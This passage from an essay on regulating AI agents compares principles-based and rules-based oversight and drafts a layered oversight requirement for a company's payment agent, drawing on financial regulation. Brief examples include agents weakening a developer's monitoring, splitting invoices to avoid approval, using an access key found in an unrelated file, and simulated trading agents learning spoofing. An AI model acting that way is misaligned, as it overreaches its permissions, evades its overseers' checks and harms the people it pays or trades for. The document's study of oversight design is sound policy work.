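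A regulator can grant temporary relief by suspending a requirement that no longer fits, or promising not to enforce it, while preparing a replacement. This can help a firm whose new product can't meet an old rule for reasons unrelated to risk. But relief can stay in place after the reason for it has gone. The American capital exemption for conduits began in 2003 as an interim measure, and regulators made it permanent the next year, three years before the conduits' losses began to fall on the banks. A regulator that suspends a rule for agents should require some other protection in the meantime and collect data on the results, so that the firms benefiting from the suspension aren't the only ones with evidence when the suspension ends.

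### How interpretations turn a principle into rules

Even if lawmakers never add a rule, a principle becomes more detailed as supervisors and courts apply it. Suppose a supervisor decides that a company lacked effective control because its agent split invoices to avoid approval, and a court decides that an employee who clicked through two hundred payments in a minute didn't really approve them. After twenty such decisions, a lawyer can give clients a list of what to do and what to avoid, and the principle works much like a set of rules.

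Firms face what Black calls "interpretative risk", the risk that whoever has the final say will disagree with their reading of a requirement. So they ask the regulator for clarification, especially where penalties are heavy, and it responds with guidance.

The process settles only questions that someone needed answered, whereas lawmakers writing in advance may cover cases that never arise. In the cost model, each published decision also reduces the £500 that a rule would save, because the next company can look up the answer. A frequently used principle therefore becomes cheaper to apply, which leaves less reason to write a separate rule.

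But nobody chooses the order in which cases arrive. An early decision about a simple agent that made 50 payments a day might establish that effective control requires a person to read the reasons for each payment. Companies could still be following that decision when their agents make 2,000 a day. Different bodies may also give different answers. Black points out that the final say may belong to a court, a regulator or an ombudsman.

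Old interpretations also don't expire on their own. A legislature can repeal a rule in one vote, but guidance, enforcement decisions and speeches remain on a regulator's website, and a cautious company will follow all of them. A regulator could publish a dated list of the interpretations that still apply to agents and withdraw the rest. It would then have a rulebook to maintain, but people could at least find and criticise it.

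### Principles first, then rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) proposes making this change deliberately for developers of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers would first set broad duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely examine how developers met those duties, and governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practice became clearer, the requirements would probably become more detailed.

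The proposed oversight is intensive. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Lawmakers could also write some rules at once, such as what information developers must report, but they would leave methods for preventing misuse unspecified because these change too quickly. American nuclear regulation largely developed in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later moving towards principles.

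Schuett and his colleagues base the proposal on seven assumptions and accept that a greater role for rules might be better if any of them is doubtful. The first is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This still holds for the most capable models. Cotra's forecast looked out of date within two months, and OpenAI could not fully explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring. The assumption holds less well for ordinary accidents. We already know, for example, that an agent may use an access key it finds in an unrelated file.

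The second assumption, that many safety practices are still new, has weakened since 2024. In January 2026 METR published a guide for laboratory staff to provisions from California, the EU, New York and Illinois, so developers now have common texts to work from. But a written procedure doesn't prove that a safeguard works, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Lawmakers can now specify more of what developers must document, but they can't yet specify a test that would prove a model safe.

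The proposal also assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. Both assumptions are largely true of safeguards inside a model, but less true of limits outside it, which banks, payment networks and software suppliers can build without knowing how the model works. Regulators are also gaining some technical capacity. Rathi said the FCA processes a billion rows of data a day and is exploring using AI agents to monitor wholesale markets. That would help it spot unusual payments or trades, but wouldn't reveal what a developer had learned from internal tests.

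METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outsider can learn a lot when a developer cooperates, but may not be able to publish the supporting evidence. METR saw internal evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing such evidence, but other experts couldn't check its conclusions if the evidence stayed secret.

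Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Withholding it could plausibly serve safety as well as commercial interests, so the episode doesn't show whether developers' incentives differ from the public's. The financial cases support that assumption more strongly, since banks and companies repeatedly chose favourable estimates or structures when these saved them money. *From Principles to Rules* leaves open whether poor incentives favour rules or principles, because a firm can abuse discretion under a principle or exploit the wording of a rule. The banking record suggests using both rules and principles.

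The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. German supervisors approved bank models that underestimated defaults, and the FSA failed to examine Northern Rock's business properly. In both cases, applying a crude limit would have required less skill from the supervisor than making a judgement did. METR's assessment supports this doubt, because even specialists with unusual access found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence. A regulator may be able to recognise a poor safety case but not to tell a good one from one that only looks good.

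The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. The largest ones can afford lawyers and expensive changes, and the model by Kotowski and colleagues suggests that a large firm may even benefit from uncertainty, by making a cheap choice early and betting that the regulator won't reverse it. Most companies that deploy agents, however, have no influence over the eventual requirement, and a small one may abandon a useful agent because it can't afford to guess wrong.

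The proposal is therefore stronger for developers than for deployers, whom it was never meant to cover. A regulator could begin with principles for how a developer makes its most capable models safe, but it should set reporting duties and some minimum safeguards from the start. Companies that use payment agents need more rules now, because the controls are familiar and many of these companies can't supply the detail that principles leave out.

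The proposal doesn't settle when principles for developers should become rules. A regulator that waits for practices to mature could wait indefinitely if they keep changing as fast as the models. It could instead review each requirement separately to check whether the same method has worked through several generations of models. A method for stopping an agent might pass that test years before a method for predicting what the agent will do.

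## Drafting an oversight requirement for a payment agent

A lawmaker writing a requirement for the company with the payment agent has to decide clause by clause what to fix in advance. Suppose the agent now makes 4,000 payments a day. (The company's figures are illustrative.) Any draft should be able to deal with four events:

- The agent pays a £36,000 invoice in four instalments of £9,000.
- After an update, the agent starts giving parts of its work to other agents.
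- The payments become too numerous for staff to review.
- A thief posing as a supplier emails new bank details, the agent sends the thief £180,000, and the real supplier demands its money.

### A fixed approval limit

The simplest draft is one sentence: "A person approves every payment above £10,000 before the agent sends it."

The four instalments comply with the requirement. The lawmaker could cover them by counting all payments to one supplier within 30 days as a single payment. But that would also cover four unrelated invoices of £3,000, and the company could still avoid the requirement by waiting until the 31st day or paying through two of the supplier's subsidiaries.

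The limit works better with delegation because it applies to the payment, whoever sends it. A £12,000 payment needs a person's approval even if a third agent makes it. But the limit doesn't cover other things those agents might do, such as accepting a price increase.

If a person had to review every payment and took two minutes over each, the work would need a small department:

4,000 payments × 2 minutes = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours

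133 hours ÷ 8 hours a day = 16.7, so 17 people

A single reviewer would have about seven seconds for each payment. An approval limit reduces the work by leaving most payments unreviewed:

| Approval limit | Payments above it each day | Hours of review | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 200 | 7 | 1 |
| £5,000 | 600 | 20 | 3 |
| £1,000 | 2,000 | 67 | 9 |
| None (a person reviews everything) | 4,000 | 133 | 17 |

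With the £10,000 limit, nobody looks at the other 3,800 payments.

For the £180,000 payment, the company complied with the draft if somebody clicked "approve", even if that person never compared the new bank details with the old ones. But the draft doesn't require a record of the click, so the company might be unable to prove that it complied. If the thief had asked for £9,000, the company would have complied even if nobody had approved the payment.

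### A bare principle

A lawmaker could instead write: "The company keeps effective control of its agent's payments."

This wording would let a supervisor object to the four instalments. It also covers delegation as written, because the company is responsible for its payments however many agents make them. But the supervisor would first have to find out about the instalments, and the wording doesn't require the company to keep records that would reveal them.

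The principle doesn't specify how many payments a person should review. A cautious company might hire all 17 reviewers and a careless one might look at three invoices a week, and both could believe they were complying. Examiners might also disagree about whether either company complied, so a company's treatment could depend on which examiner it got.

The bare principle works worst in the £180,000 dispute. The company would argue that one successful fraud doesn't prove a lack of control, and the supervisor would find it hard to ignore the loss when judging controls that had looked adequate the day before. The banks also complained about being judged in hindsight over PPI.

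### A draft in layers

A longer draft can combine a principle with a few fixed duties and some detail that expires:

1. The company ensures that its agents pay only what it owes, to the right account, and that it finds and corrects mistakes quickly.
2. It names one person who answers for the agents and can stop them without asking anyone else.
3. A system that the agents can't alter records each payment, the invoice behind it, the agent that sent it and anyone who approved it. The company keeps these records for six years.
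4. The company can stop all its agents' payments within five minutes, and tests this every three months.
5. It tells the supervisor within 72 hours of discovering wrong payments that total more than £50,000.
6. Until 31 December 2028, a company satisfies clause 1 if its bank enforces a daily limit across all its accounts, a person approves each payment above £10,000 and each change of bank details, and staff check 100 of the other payments each day, chosen at random (or all of them, if there are fewer).
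7. If a main purpose of an arrangement is to escape one of these duties, and nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to pay suppliers, the supervisor may disregard it.
8. The company reviews its controls before an agent gets a new model, a new permission or the ability to direct other agents. If agents' abilities change enough to weaken the checks in clause 6, the supervisor reviews that clause before it expires.

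Apart from the clause against avoidance, which needs a longer explanation, the case for and against each clause is as follows:

| Clause | Financial result behind it | Cost | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and outcome | Banks could owe compensation for PPI sales that broke no specific rule | Advice on what the words require | A supervisor may apply new expectations to old conduct |
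| 2. Responsible person | Knight Capital had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect its faulty router | Part of a manager's time | The company may only have chosen someone to blame |
| 3. Protected records | Researchers exposed German banks' low risk estimates by comparing them with actual defaults | Connecting the agent to old accounting software | Nobody may read them |
| 4. Tested stop | Knight's router caused a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes | Late payments during tests | It does nothing until someone notices a fault |
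| 5. Incident reports | Banks' conflicting values for Greek bonds came to light because supervisors and investors could compare them | Staff time during an emergency | A company that doesn't look for mistakes has none to report |
| 6. Expiring safe harbour | Basel III's output floor limits the effect of banks' own estimates | About ten hours of review a day | Companies may do this and nothing more |
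| 8. Review after changes | Knight moved part of its old code without retesting the rest | 24 working days a year, if updates come monthly and each review takes two days | The company may not know that the developer has updated the model |

The ten hours in the safe harbour come from 200 approvals and 100 random checks, at two minutes each. Two people could do that work, compared with 17 for a full review. Staff would also have to check changes to bank details, which takes longer if they phone the supplier.

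The five-minute deadline for stopping the agent is worth having because the agent makes about eight payments a minute over an eight-hour day. It would make about 42 more payments before the deadline, compared with 375 if stopping it took as long as it did at Knight.

A company with ten employees can easily meet the safe harbour. If its agent makes 40 payments a day, someone can check them all in 80 minutes. The protected records and the stop are harder, because such a company can't build either and would have to buy them from its bank or accounting software supplier. The supervisor could let a supplier prove once that these features work, so each customer only has to test its own settings.

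Under the layered draft, the company has to review its controls before it lets the agent delegate to other agents. The bank's daily limit applies to their combined payments, so ten agents can't spend more in a day than one could. If an update lets the agent delegate without the company's knowledge, the unfamiliar agents will at least appear in the payment records.

In the £180,000 dispute, those records would show who approved the new bank details. A company that followed the safe harbour would have met its duty to the supervisor, but it would normally still owe the supplier, because the payment to the thief didn't settle the supplier's invoice. Bank customers couldn't sue over breaches of the FSA's Principles, so the lawmaker should state whether suppliers can sue over a breach of this requirement.

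The records would also link the four £9,000 payments to one invoice, so the split would be easy to find. The clause against avoidance determines what the supervisor can do about it.

### Anti-avoidance clauses in tax and accounting

Clause 7 adapts the test in Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*. The rule covers an arrangement if a main purpose was to gain a tax advantage. The arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Signs of abuse include contrived steps, results that conflict with the policy behind the law, and an intention to exploit the law's shortcomings. HMRC, the British tax authority, can then cancel the advantage through "just and reasonable" adjustments.

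As Tax Journal (2012) explained when the rule was in draft, the repeated "reasonable" protects the taxpayer even if the judge considers the arrangement unreasonable, as long as the judge accepts that someone else could reasonably disagree. HMRC also has to prove its case. The test was deliberately narrow, and HMRC guidance (2020) says an expert study group had recommended a rule aimed only at abusive schemes.

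Under a similar test, a supervisor could treat the four instalments as a single £36,000 payment if the supplier had sent one invoice, payable at once. Instalments that the contract had always provided for would still count as separate payments. The Act's test depends mostly on the purpose of the arrangement, which suits cases where an agent splits an invoice without anyone at the company intending it. A clause for agents should not depend on whether anyone intended to exploit a gap.

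HMRC must normally consult an advisory panel before it uses the rule. Goodall (2017), in *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*, reported the panel's first published opinion, which came four years after the rule took effect and concerned a scheme that rewarded key employees with gold bullion. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived employment schemes.

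By 2021 HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's few opinions, according to the same review. One opinion can cover many taxpayers who used substantially the same arrangement (GAAR Advisory Panel, *GAAR procedures for dealing with referred cases*). The count of 19 is a minimum, because HMRC publishes only opinions it can anonymise (HMRC, *Tax avoidance*, 2017). The rule is still in use. In January the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) gave an opinion on an inheritance tax scheme, and in July it rejected another pay scheme.

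Courts have done much less to settle what the rule means. According to Tax Journal, HMRC first relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal in 2023, in another case about gold bullion. The UK tax tribunal decision records that HMRC raised the anti-abuse rule only in case its other arguments failed. Those arguments succeeded, so the tribunal didn't have to apply the rule. The upper tribunal found no arguable grounds for appeal in 2024 (Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024)). Tax Journal suggests that few people challenge HMRC because losing can bring a penalty of 60% of the tax.

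The panel is meant to prevent uneven enforcement, but HMRC's commissioners appoint its members, according to its official page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every opinion so far had favoured HMRC. HMRC may have referred only clear cases. That would benefit the taxpayers it left alone, but *Tax Adviser* complains that other taxpayers learn little from so many similar opinions about where the boundary is.

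A panel for payment agents could include members whom the supervisor doesn't appoint, and it should publish opinions on borderline cases as well as obvious ones. It would also have to work faster, because in four years an agent's model might change many times, and the company could have dropped the disputed arrangement long before the panel considered it. Even honest companies might avoid unusual payment terms for fear of an investigation.

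Accounting gives companies a similar power through the "true and fair" override, under which a company departs from an accounting standard if following it would make the accounts misleading. The international version limits this to "extremely rare circumstances" and requires the company to disclose the departure. The Accountant reports that Britain's accounting regulator has said this wording doesn't release directors from their legal duty to approve only accounts that give a true and fair view.

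Companies hardly ever use the international override. The IFRS Foundation's *Fair Presentation and Compliance with IFRS Accounting Standards (IAS 1)* (2025) reports what staff heard when they asked standard-setters, securities regulators and accounting firms about it. All 17 respondents, including an association of companies that prepare accounts, had seen it in very few cases or none. The person who raised the matter had complained that some people treated the clause as an unrestricted override. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Fair Presentation and Compliance with IFRS Accounting Standards* (2026) records the decision to leave the wording unchanged because such cases were so rare.

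British companies used their own version often enough for researchers to study it. *An Empirical Investigation of the True and Fair Override* (Livne and McNichols, 2009) found that overrides significantly increased reported income and equity where companies quantified the effect. Companies with the most costly overrides performed worse and published less informative accounts than comparable companies, while those with less costly overrides did not. An earlier version of the study (Livne and McNichols, 2001), covering 1998 to 2000, found no sign that companies used the override in response to falling performance. These results are a reason to be suspicious of the most costly overrides, but they don't prove widespread abuse.

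They also support giving the power in clause 7 only to the supervisor. A company that thinks the safe harbour produces absurd results can use another method and defend it under clause 1, so it doesn't need permission to ignore the fixed duties.

A rarely used clause may still deter people, but it may also have fallen out of use. AB magazine's *Where accounting gets creative* calls the true and fair override "a bit of a nuclear option" that, to its author's knowledge, no court has tested. The author suspects that auditors rarely demand even extra disclosure because it isn't customary. The supervisor of payment agents could keep its clause in use by starting with a small consequence, such as counting the four instalments as one payment, and reserving fines for companies that split a payment again.

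### Two published proposals

The layered draft assumes that the company has a supervisor, as a bank does. A furniture manufacturer that uses an agent to pay for timber probably doesn't have one. *Regulating at the Speed of Autonomy* (2026), an August paper on Australia's approach to AI, concludes that a principles-based model depends on a body that can enforce it across industries, with powers to order remedies and to punish.

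The paper starts from financial regulation and examines whether other industries could extend their existing duties to AI agents instead of replacing those duties. One of its reference points is CPS 230, the operational risk standard for Australian banks, insurers and pension funds. Australia's government has taken a similar approach with its own agencies. It issued guidance on agents to supplement its technical standard for AI and left the existing requirements in force, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

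Most of the layered draft could be added to rules that banks already follow, which would save time. The draft adds fixed duties because a general duty to keep operations resilient doesn't necessarily require a company to keep an agent's records where the agent can't change them. The paper's cases include Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed welfare debts from people who didn't owe them. The government ran the scheme, so the case clearly shows the need for an independent enforcer. The paper also assesses whether Australia's new Office of AI meets that need.

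A lawmaker without such a body could place some of the duties on banks, as the Market Access Rule makes brokers responsible for controls. Banks could enforce the daily limit and the stop for all their business customers, and bank supervisors could check that both work. The company would still be responsible for the named person, the records and the review of new abilities, but a supervisor would have no regular reason to check them.

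Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, put more of the enforcement into software. They propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance:

- Controls beside each model monitor its behaviour, can halt it within milliseconds and write every intervention to a log that nobody can alter.
- Systems at each firm combine the data from all its models and turn policies, such as a maximum daily loss, into automatic checks.
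- Software run by regulators looks for patterns across firms.
- Independent auditors examine the whole arrangement.

The design also gives agents more freedom when their work is less risky. An agent that deals with customers may need human approval, while one doing low-risk internal work can act alone.

A control running alongside the model could add up everything the payment agent had paid against an invoice and stop the second £9,000 instalment before it left, whereas the layered draft relies on finding the split afterwards. The regulators' software would fill a larger gap by comparing payments across companies. If 50 companies each paid the same thief £9,000, clause 5 wouldn't require any of them to report it, but the software could spot the shared account.

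The evidence for the design comes from earlier studies of simulated markets, which found that trading agents could learn spoofing, or placing orders they don't intend to complete to move prices. In one simulation, adding a model trained to detect spoofing eventually forced the trading model to behave honestly. Kurshan and colleagues use these results to suggest parts for their four layers, but they don't test the layers together. They also expected the design to work alongside SR 11-7, which American regulators have since replaced with guidance that doesn't cover agents.

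Real-time controls at several levels would cost far more than two reviewers, and a ten-person company could use them only if its bank or software supplier provided them. One level of Kurshan and colleagues' proposal would let regulators send compulsory updates directly to firms' controls, which could replace an outdated approval limit in hours. But a mistaken update could block legitimate payments at every company at once, and companies would have no chance to object before it took effect. A regulator could reduce that risk by testing each update at a few volunteer companies first and letting the others switch back to the previous version if payments fail.
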